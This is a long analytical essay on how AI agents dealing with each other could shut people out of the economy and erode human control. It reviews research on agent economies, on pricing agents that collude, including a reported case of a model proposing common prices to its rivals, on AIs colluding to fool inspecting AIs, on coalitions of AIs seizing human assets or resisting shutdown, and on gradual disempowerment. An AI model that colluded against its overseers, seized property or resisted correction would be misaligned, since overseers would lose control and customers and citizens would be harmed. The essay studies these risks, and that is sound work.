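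Some people expect powerful AIs to ignore us as we ignore ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this comparison is wrong about why we ignore ants. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes, looking for leaks inside walls or chasing other insects away from crops. She roughly estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 worth of sugar a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

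We can't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. They may also lack the memory to keep an agreement for five minutes. Dealing with them is so difficult that no gain from trade would make it worthwhile. People can already talk to AIs, so Grace concludes that this obstacle won't apply to us. Even if an AI had many concepts that we could never understand, a few simple ones would be enough for a lot of useful trade.

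Communication helps only those who have something to offer, however, and Grace concedes that ants may be better placed than people in this respect. Ants can do many things that we can't, but AIs may eventually be able to do everything that we can. She thinks people might keep some niche uses for a while. Critics reply that an AI that kept people only for their usefulness would sooner or later find something better suited to the work, because human bodies are the best possible means for very few purposes. Others object that AIs still depend on people for almost everything physical, and that nobody has explained convincingly how this dependence would end. Both may be right, since the objection describes the present and the critics describe a distant future, but neither argument shows how much time separates the two.

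### When AIs get better at working together

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, examines what happens to human jobs as AI improves in two separate ways, competence and coordination. Competence is how well an agent performs tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is how well it works with colleagues, which determines how large a firm can grow before misunderstandings and conflicting aims cancel out the benefits of dividing up the work.

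The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. Every product needs both skills, so a balanced team has a competence of 5, while a coder or writer working alone has 1.8. The coordinators score only 1 at both tasks, but they score 0.97 at coordination, compared with 0.75 for the coders and writers. Firms can rent as many identical AI agents as they like for 1 each, whereas the number of people is fixed. People have 0.25 without a job, so they stop working if a job pays less than that.

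A firm's best size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is the average coordination of its members. When c is 0.75, the best size is 6, and when c is 0.95, it is 34. When c is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per member than a smaller one. Greater competence raises output at every size but doesn't change the best size.

Firms sell to a large market, which buys any amount at a fixed price, and to a niche market with limited demand. The table shows what happens to the people at different levels of AI ability.

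| AI's abilities | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Work for 4.15 | Work for 2.41 |
| About average for a human in both respects | Work for 2.90 | Work for 1.30 |
| Better than any human at tasks only | Work for 0.39 | Work for 0.48 |
| Coordination above 1, but not better than the best human at every task | Keep their jobs | Some lose their jobs |
| Coordination above 1, and better than any human at tasks | Keep their jobs | Lose their jobs |

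Better task skills in AI cut the pay of coders and writers by more than 90% but don't put anyone out of work. Once coordination passes 1, a single giant AI firm supplies the large market, while coders and writers keep their jobs in the niche market. The last row describes an AI that has only just passed both thresholds. Imas and colleagues don't consider what happens to jobs if that AI keeps improving.

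Jobs can also disappear suddenly. In a second version, people stop working if they earn less than 1. If AI coordination stays at 0.96 and the AIs' task skills rise from 3 to 3.4, a firm that employs both people and AIs gradually replaces its human coders and writers. If the AIs' task skills stay at 4 and their coordination rises instead, all twelve human coders and writers keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. Then they all lose their jobs at once, because firms made up only of AIs can produce more cheaply than human firms.

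This supports premise 5 in one respect, since AIs can push people out by working together better, without improving at any task. But the model doesn't treat dealings between people and AIs as especially difficult. Each agent has the same coordination score with all its colleagues, so a person who coordinates well is just as useful among AIs as among people. If AIs found people especially hard to work with, mixed firms would do worse than the model predicts, and people who work alongside AIs would have the most to lose.

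Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. They expect that regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity will prevent a single giant firm from forming in practice. Teams of AIs also seem far from the threshold. According to an estimate they cite, doubling the size of a team increases its output by only about 40% to 60%, although this leaves out the value of finishing sooner.

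### Different kinds of outsiders

People with good agents take part in deals through them, but they can still lose to people with better agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect bargaining between agents to speed up as share trading did, with far more negotiations than people could conduct. Small advantages would then add up. An agent that does 20 cents better on each deal gains its owner $2 over ten deals and $2,000 over ten thousand.

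People without agents face the disadvantage shown in the worked example, which is the easiest one to remedy. An agent that costs 3 and saves 14 is worth buying, and a trade association or a government could provide one to people who can't afford it. That would not help people who refuse on principle to let software act for them.

Displaced workers need something other than an agent, because AIs can do their work for less. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which employment of junior staff in exposed occupations fell by 7.7% to 19%, while senior staff kept their jobs and pay. On online freelance platforms, job numbers and workers' earnings both fell after generative AI appeared, and the remaining jobs were more complex. A freelance translator sells in a similar market. However, people were still doing the hiring on those platforms, so these losses are evidence of the effects of AI being able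 to do the work, not of AI agents preferring to deal with each other.

Deals between AI agents affect people who had no wish to join them. In their survey of the economics of AI agents, Hadfield and Koh write that if many shopping agents share a bias towards certain marketplaces, prices stop reflecting what people want, which also affects people who do their own shopping. But agents' errors can help bystanders too. They cite a model in which agents' imperfect choices lower prices, in some cases by enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

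Easier dealing among agents could even include some people who would otherwise be left out. Tomašev and his co-authors imagine two people whose assistants both want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One assistant gives way in return for compensation from the other, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. On an ordinary booking site, whoever misses out gets nothing, because arranging compensation would be more trouble than it was worth.

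### Open and closed agent economies

Tomašev and his co-authors at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Such an economy is intentional if people design it for a purpose such as safe testing, or emergent if it arises without planning as companies adopt agents. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. In an emergent, fully permeable economy, agents trade in the same markets as people.

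Premise 5 resembles one of the possibilities they mention, that a barrier could arise unintentionally because people and AIs have practical difficulty dealing with each other. But on the present course, they expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy.

They also see advantages in a partial barrier. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices, and a similar crisis among AI agents could spread to the rest of the economy. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, might contain the damage. With a complete barrier, people would get nothing from the agents' work.

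Measuring permeability on a single scale misses the difference between barriers that stop people from selling to agents and barriers that stop the agents' crises from reaching people. People would be best off with only the second kind. In the worst case they would have only the first, so they couldn't earn anything in the agent economy but would still suffer when it crashed. No single company can choose between these arrangements, because permeability depends on the decisions of everyone who connects an agent to a market. Tomašev and colleagues therefore regard it as a collective action problem.

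### Rules for agent markets

Outsiders who suffer a loss need someone to hold responsible. Hadfield and Koh point out that markets among people depend on legal identity, which societies had to invent. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or go to court to enforce a contract. Companies today must register before they can sue or be sued. When Hadfield and Koh wrote in late 2025, there was no comparable system for AI agents.

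The law could make AI agents accountable by requiring each one to have a registered person or company that answers for everything it does. But courts rarely hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent, and someone who tells an agent to make a million dollars may foresee very little of what it does.

Alternatively, an agent could become a legal person, like a corporation, so that victims could sue it directly. This would help them only if the agent owned assets that a court could seize. An owner could abuse the arrangement by giving a risky agent very little money and regularly withdrawing its profits, as some people do with shell companies.

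Records of past behaviour would let buyers avoid agents that cheat. But a single accident on record could exclude an agent permanently, or buyers could all choose the same few agents with long, spotless histories. A translator's newly hired agent would then struggle to find its first customer. Records are of little use if agents can alter them. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical result that cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records, but can sometimes survive among shorter-lived players.

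Governments might also license agents for sensitive fields such as law and finance and restrict them to approved platforms, which would make the agents easier to monitor. But if a platform admitted only licensed agents and a freelancer couldn't afford a licence, the licensing requirement would create the same artificial barrier as the access fee in the worked example.

### Software that keeps prices high

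The best-measured harm to outsiders comes from pricing software. Customers are a party to each sale but have no say in whether the sellers compete. In a simulated market, researchers can measure the harm because they can calculate what customers would have paid if the sellers had competed.

According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the idea that pricing algorithms might collude by themselves dates from around 2015. The idea became widely known through an experiment that Emilio Calvano and three other economists published in 2020. They gave competing sellers a simple program that tried out prices and gradually learned which were most profitable. The programs could not communicate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both returned to the high price.

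Many people doubted that this would happen in real markets, because such programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told the agents to avoid competing or that their rival was a machine. In the main experiment, prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions tested. They were higher when the instructions reminded the agents to protect profits than when they mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. With the reminder about profits, total profits came close to those of a monopoly.

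Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affected what they did. When they restarted the simulation partway through and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. In the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

Sellers in real markets may use different models, so Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets with four sellers and the cheapest model from each of four developers. Each unit costs 1 to make. Competition would bring the price to 1.33, and a monopolist owning all four sellers would charge 2.05. If all four charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 a round, compared with 0.08 under competition. But a seller who drops to 1.50 while the others hold their price earns 0.34. Each seller is therefore tempted to undercut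 the others, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the sellers' cooperation harms everyone else.

The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured.

| Sellers | Average price | Share of extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
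| Four GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition because their prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying. Those who remained paid more than a monopolist would have charged. Customers can thus suffer even when the sellers' software fails to collude successfully.

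Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured more of the extra profit than four copies of either model, but a market with one seller of each kind was close to competitive. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, are more optimistic. Two identical agents that took long-run profit into account charged 22% more than the competitive price. The premium fell to 10% when one of them considered only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. The premium was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But a large and a small version of the same model still charged 21% more than the competitive price, because the small one followed the large one's lead.

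Lee's four Claude sellers, by comparison, charged over 40% more than the competitive price. The two studies used different models and instructions, so neither figure is a good guide to four-seller markets in general. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that results also depend on how a company uses the model. Agents that chose a new price every round after seeing rivals' past prices kept prices high. Agents that received summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

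Researchers disagree about how much these findings reveal about real shops. In the older experiments, the programs may have charged high prices simply because they hadn't explored enough to learn that undercutting was profitable. Keppo and colleagues reply that high prices harm customers whatever the cause. They also acknowledge that there is little public data because companies began using language models for pricing only recently. The strongest real-world evidence is still the rise in margins at German petrol stations. Lee notes that margins rose only after both local competitors had adopted pricing software, whereas software that merely set prices better should have raised margins for a single adopter too.

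None of these language-model experiments included human sellers, so they don't show that AI agents compete less aggressively with each other than with a human. The sellers also exchanged no messages, so the results didn't depend on easy negotiation. Agents that can communicate may coordinate more closely. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

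Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes an experiment in which a ban in the agents' instructions did not reduce collusion, but an outside system that enforced the rules did. Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions did affect GPT-5-mini, so their effect may vary between models.

Customers' own agents could help by asking more sellers for offers, which takes them little effort. If the premium really falls to 3% with five sellers, this would be an effective defence, but only if the agents compared the offers properly. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents, at the customers' expense. An agent that accepts the first proposal it receives, as many did in Microsoft's simulated market, gives sellers little reason to lower their prices.

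## From exclusion to loss of human control when many AIs hold power

A translator who loses a job to an AI agent still has a vote, some savings and the protection of the courts. Premise 6 is that being left out of the economy eventually makes people lose these too. This could happen quickly if AIs with their own goals form a coalition and take what people have, which would require unusually good cooperation among the AIs. It could also happen slowly, mostly through competition, if companies and governments replace people one decision at a time until they no longer need them.

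### Twenty superintelligences

Yudkowsky describes the quick route in points 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin*. Point 34 concerns a world with twenty superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person, with different goals. People can't take part in the schemes these AIs use to coordinate, for instance because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He concludes that the AIs would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

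Point 35 is an objection to using AIs as checks on one another. Suppose people ask one AI to design microscopic machines and a second AI to inspect the designs for traps. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the inspector secretly wants paperclips. Although their goals conflict, the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any inspector that lets its designs through. If the inspector can verify this commitment, both AIs gain by betraying the people. Yudkowsky adds a simpler version, in which the designer hides the code for a third superintelligence in its design. The inspector, unlike the people, can see that this third AI would divide the universe between the designer and the inspector.

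The two AIs don't have to like each other or want similar things to make a deal. If people would otherwise shut both of them down, each would do better with half the universe, or a coin toss for all of it, than with nothing. The deal fails only if their goals are so opposed that one would rather lose everything than let the other have a share.

The conclusion needs three things to be true:

- The AIs have aims of their own and put them before the aims of their principals.
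- They can verify each other's commitments in a way that people can't.
- They gain more by excluding people than by including them.

The AIs must also be powerful enough to do this without being stopped. An agent loyal to its manufacturer has no use for half the universe, so the first condition rules out most of the agents in earlier sections. The second condition holds for short programs, but nobody has shown that it holds for neural networks. The agents in the July 2026 attack cooperated without meeting the second condition, but they shared a goal.

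AIs might manage with weaker commitments. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein describes how they could build up collective action, starting with strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then pooling money for research that benefits all of them, adopting voting rules, and finally funding a police force through taxes. They could even fight a guerrilla war without a government. These methods make the second condition less important, but they also weaken the case for excluding people, because people understand strikes, votes and taxes and could join a coalition that relied on them.

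### A coalition with three options

To illustrate the third condition, suppose two AIs can produce 10 together if they ignore humanity and 12 if they trade with it. Including humanity reduces their output by c, for example because they have to wait for people and explain things to them. They include people if 12 − c is more than 10, so c must be below 2.

The AIs may also be able to take human assets worth 4 at a cost of 1. Added to the 10 they produce alone, this gives them 13, more than they could get from trade even if dealing with people cost nothing. But after robbing humanity, each AI may worry that the other will rob it. If this loss of trust reduces their combined payoff by L, they get 13 − L from seizure, which is better than inclusion only if L is below 1 + c. When c is above 2, they would otherwise ignore people and get 10, so seizure is better for them if L is below 3.

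| Cost of including people (c) | Include | Ignore | Seize | Seizure pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 13 − L | L is below 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 13 − L | L is below 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 13 − L | L is below 3 |

Making people easier to deal with helps to protect them, but if L is low enough, the AIs still do better by seizing their property, even when c is 0. The example also shows that exclusion can happen without expropriation. If c is 3 and L is 4, premise 5 is true and the AIs stop trading with people, but people keep everything they owned before.

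### One law for people and AIs

The economist Robin Hanson thinks L would be large. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares a future with vastly more capable robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. The retiree has few skills to sell and needn't share the locals' values, but needs them to respect property. Hanson argues that if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" even though they no longer ran the world.

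In the example, if the AIs break this law by seizing property from humans, they also weaken the protection it gives their own property. Suppose that after the seizure each AI spends 1.5 on guarding its property against the other. L is then 3, so seizure yields 10, which is less than the 11 that trade would yield if c is 1.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why such a law could hold without any kindness towards people. Law works because a large majority has in effect promised to side with the victim whenever a smaller group attacks someone. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over most of that majority in secret, and everyone they approach has a reason to report them. Even a successful robbery would set a precedent that made it easier to rob the next minority, and some of the robbers would have to expect to be in that minority.

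Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, uses Alaska to make the same point. Apart from federal property, Alaska's wealth is roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody's property would then be safe, and the economy would collapse. He expects people to be protected for the same reason, even when their work is worthless and they live off their investments. In the example, trade with people would then be worth nothing, so L would have to be at least 3 to protect them.

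In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that people whom AIs outcompete at everything can hold shares or live on taxes from AI companies only if the present system of law and property survives. He concludes that AIs need a stake in that system too.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think L would be close to zero. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, points out that nobody regards a farmer as a thief for taking eggs from his own hens. AIs could likewise respect each other's property but not ours, and still trust each other. They might inspect each other's minds to confirm that they can be trusted, or jointly build a new AI that they all trust. The supplement also describes an imaginary city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey them. Few people would expect those laws to last, even though nobody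 could predict exactly when they would fall.

Assadi considers the objection that AIs might coordinate too well to need property rights. He replies that even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide information or can't bind themselves, and that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. One side could also plant a back door in an AI that both had helped to build. He argues that being worse at coordination isn't enough to get humans robbed, since Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though it is far better organised than he is.

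But a state stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller, whereas in the worrying case the AIs are the strongest party. Assadi accepts that there are historical exceptions, such as nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British settlers took everything from people who shared no legal system with them and had no authorities to negotiate with. He infers that people would be in most danger if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, and much safer if many kinds of AI joined human organisations gradually. He expects the gradual case, and puts the chance of AI software rapidly improving itself at 5–10%. Some of his evidence has quickly become dated, such as models' difficulty with booking a flight.

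L could be small even if AIs can't read each other's minds. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* concedes that law would protect people less in a society with one obvious dividing line, because if everyone expects the robbery to stop at humans, no AI needs to fear being next. It proposes blurring the line with many kinds of AI, mixtures of human and machine, and ordinary trade and friendship across the boundary. Different laws for people and AIs would sharpen the line, and so might the separate currency for agents that Tomašev and colleagues consider as a defence against crashes.

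### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, focus on what AIs would gain from trading with people. They start from current law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to switch the first off. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first. Their model treats this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by trying to disempower or destroy the other.

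Salib and Goldstein argue that threats won't help, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has little more to lose. A promise not to switch it off isn't credible either, because people would lose whatever the AI gained from it and would be tempted to break it. The two sides also couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue.

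They propose instead that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People could then buy a cure for a disease from an AI and pay with computing power. Courts can enforce a deal of that size, and each deal gives both sides more to lose in a war.

In the coalition example, repeated trade can make up for a small L. If c is 1, trade brings the AIs an extra 1 each year. If seizure brings a single gain of 3, trade is worth more from the fourth year on, even if L is 0. But if the AIs seize power stations that produce 4 every year, the gains from trade never exceed those from seizure. The proposal therefore works best when the AIs value people's future work more than what people already own.

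The value of that work depends on comparative advantage, and Salib and Goldstein explain how that value could disappear. If AIs are short of computer chips, they might pay people to look after the servers and keep the chips for harder work, since people don't run on chips. If AIs are short of energy, people use energy the AIs need, which would give the AIs a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply. Salib and Goldstein think more capable AIs might escape the energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

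If AIs have legal rights, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will cooperate and to attack if the other will attack, so peace still isn't guaranteed. Those rights could help by showing AIs that people intend to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein write that the proposed rights might also no longer favour peace if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves. They would therefore deny AIs any right to reproduce without oversight. They would also deny them rights to improve themselves and to keep their activities private.

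One objection is that rights would let AIs grow rich and buy the means to attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference to weak AIs, which people can control anyway, or to extremely strong ones, which have nothing to gain from people. For AIs in between, they expect conflict without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. They admit that the delay could be disastrous if people might have won an earlier war but couldn't win a later one. To reduce that risk, they would let AIs keep their rights only as long as the AIs didn't use their wealth to become more dangerous.

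This reply depends on the assumption that both sides would otherwise attack. Developers today routinely retrain and replace their models without conflict. If they can continue to do so, granting rights gives up some control to prevent a war that would not have happened.

### Would the AIs fight each other?

AIs with rival goals threaten each other as well as people, as in Hendrycks' warning about AIs in perpetual conflict. This rivalry gives people some hope. The two AIs in the example have to divide the 13 they end up with. If they expect to lose 3 by fighting over it, they are better off trading with people from the start, provided c is below 2.

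People could also pay one AI to betray the other. With c at 1 and L at 0, each AI gets 5.5 from trade and 6.5 from seizure. If one of them warns humanity in time, the plan fails and both go back to trading, so a reward of more than 1 would make the warning worthwhile. The other AI could offer up to its own extra gain of 1 to prevent the warning, so people might have to pay slightly more than 2. That is still less than the 4 they would lose in a seizure.

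The bribe works only if the AI trusts people to pay, which is another argument for enforceable contracts between people and AIs. It also works only if the AIs haven't already bound themselves to the plan. If they can make the verifiable commitments that Yudkowsky describes in point 35, neither can accept the bribe. Premise 2 matters more here than anywhere else in the argument.

Rivalry could also make AIs attack before they are likely to win. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of defeating humanity today and would then have an even chance against a single rival, giving it a 5% chance overall. If it waits a year, its chance against humanity rises to 30%, but it would then face nine equally strong rivals, and its overall chance falls to 3%. It does better to attack now, although it will probably fail. In a world like this, people would see several failed attempts before one succeeded, and could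 respond to them.

AIs that expect to fight each other may still remove humanity first. People wouldn't necessarily be safe if the AIs did fight. European empires fought each other for centuries while taking land from other peoples, and a war between AIs could destroy the farms and power grids that people depend on.

War between AIs and people isn't inevitable, because it wastes resources that the two sides could share. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80%. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 40% is better for both.

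The same logic applies to the coalition example when c is 1 and L is 0. With trade, the AIs have 11 and people keep assets worth 4, a total of 15. After a seizure, the AIs have 13 and people have nothing. If people hand over more than 2 but less than 4, both sides are better off than with a seizure. But people could still be disempowered without a seizure, because they would have given up over half of what they own and nothing would stop the AIs from demanding more later.

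Goldstein gives three reasons why such bargains might fail. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. The sides may lack shared reference points, such as borders, cities and prisoners, that help human enemies limit a war. And AIs may keep gaining power, which makes any agreement temporary. Suppose the AIs' chance of winning will rise from 50% to 80% next year. They could then expect 64% from a war, so they would accept no less, leaving people at most 36%. People can expect 40% by fighting now, so they might attack first unless the AIs can bind themselves not to use their new strength. Goldstein recommends better measurement, limits on the growth of AI capabilities, and a place for AIs in democratic institutions.

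*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes a possible outcome between war and partnership, in which AIs deal with each other voluntarily, with checks and balances, but act towards people like a government that nobody can restrain. The US constitution works partly because politicians can collude only to a limited extent, and AIs might not be limited in this way.

### The production web

The coalition and war scenarios both require AIs to act deliberately against people. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which humanity dies out without anyone planning it.

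In one scenario, companies adopt software that helps managers and soon replaces them. Companies that don't automate fall behind. Mostly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade with each other faster than outsiders can follow, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to monitor them. People receive many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies do any harm. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies and can't stop them. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

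Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow. Critch calls this kind of development a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step. Fixing or shutting down a single AI wouldn't stop it, because competition would reward another company for taking over its role.

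The ease with which AIs deal with each other matters in this story because it lets the web stop dealing with slower companies. The companies in the web don't need a pact against humanity. A pact appears only in the fastest version of the story, where three automated organisations cover the planet with factories and agree to divide it into three sectors to avoid fighting each other.

Critics object that the companies in the story have stopped serving their owners, which is an ordinary failure to make an AI do what people want. Competition forces a company to produce efficiently, but it doesn't determine what the owners do with the profits. A loyal AI manager would tell its board that the water was running out and spend money to secure more.

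In the story's defence, AIs can be more or less loyal, and a board may approve each step that reduces its oversight. If rival companies let software decide in seconds, the board will let its own software do the same, even though it would prefer everyone to slow down. People could therefore lose oversight even if their machines are fairly loyal, but this doesn't explain why the machines would let their owners die of thirst. That would happen only if the AIs had acquired other goals or the owners had lost the power to give them orders.

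### How people could lose their hold on the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how owners and voters might lose that power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, these systems can't run without human work, so even a cruel government has to keep enough people alive and working. This second safeguard has always existed, so nobody has seen what happens without it.

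In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI takes over the work, most people lose the income that gives them influence as customers, and they can no longer put pressure on employers by striking. Kulveit and his co-authors expect companies to automate even if they have doubts, because AI workers are easy to copy and face few of the taxes and regulations that apply to human workers. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would speed up automation.

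A state depends on its citizens partly for taxes. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, 60 of it as wages and 40 as profits, and taxes both at 30%. It raises 18 from wages and 12 from profits. Then AI triples output to 300, with wages falling to 15 and profits rising to 285. The state now raises 4.5 from wages and 85.5 from profits. Its revenue has tripled, but only 5% of it comes from wages. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. If AI also did the work of officials, police and soldiers, a government would no longer need people in those jobs to agree to carry out its orders.

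Each loss of human influence would make the next more likely. AI companies could spend their growing wealth on shaping laws and public opinion, and favourable laws would make them richer still. Governments could use AI to influence what citizens believe, which would make it harder for people to organise against their loss of influence.

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people live well on investments or a basic income but direct a shrinking part of the economy. For example, if their income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share would fall by 98%. In the more severe one, AIs bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

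The weakest step in this argument is from losing jobs to losing political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments compete for their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one when oil made it rich. But pensioners live among people who do work, and every oil state has still needed its own officials and soldiers. These examples show that votes can still count when some people don't work, or when part of the state's income doesn't come from people's work. They don't show whether votes would still count if hardly anyone were needed.

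Ownership could also keep exclusion from leading to a loss of human control. If citizens own shares in the AI companies, the state still taxes people's income, though it comes from shares instead of work. If only a few people own the companies, power passes to them, and most people lose control although humanity as a whole hasn't. In both cases, owners can give orders only while courts enforce their claims. Someone on the slow route would therefore rely, like Hanson's retirees, on the law to protect them once they can no longer protect themselves.

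Competition alone can drive most of this process, and cooperation among AIs would mainly make it faster or harder to reverse.

| Area | What competition does by itself | What cooperation among AIs could add |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Companies replace people so as not to fall behind | Automated companies trade among themselves and drop human suppliers |
| Taxes | Revenue shifts from wages to profits | Companies threaten together to leave a country that taxes them |
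| Law | Countries loosen their rules to attract companies | Companies refuse together to supply a government that regulates them |
| Property | Rising prices force people without assets out of the market | A coalition seizes what the remaining owners won't sell |

Kulveit and colleagues stress that their scenario involves no coordinated power-seeking, and that it could happen even if each AI did what its designers intended. They know of no concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

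Better cooperation could also slow the process. Two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma if both would rather keep human managers and each automates only because the other might. Loyal agents that could bind both companies to a common limit would free them from it. This fits one of Critch's own suggestions, to reduce competitive pressure through more cooperative ways of interacting. Governments would have to permit such agreements and watch them closely, because cartels also work by having competitors promise to hold back.
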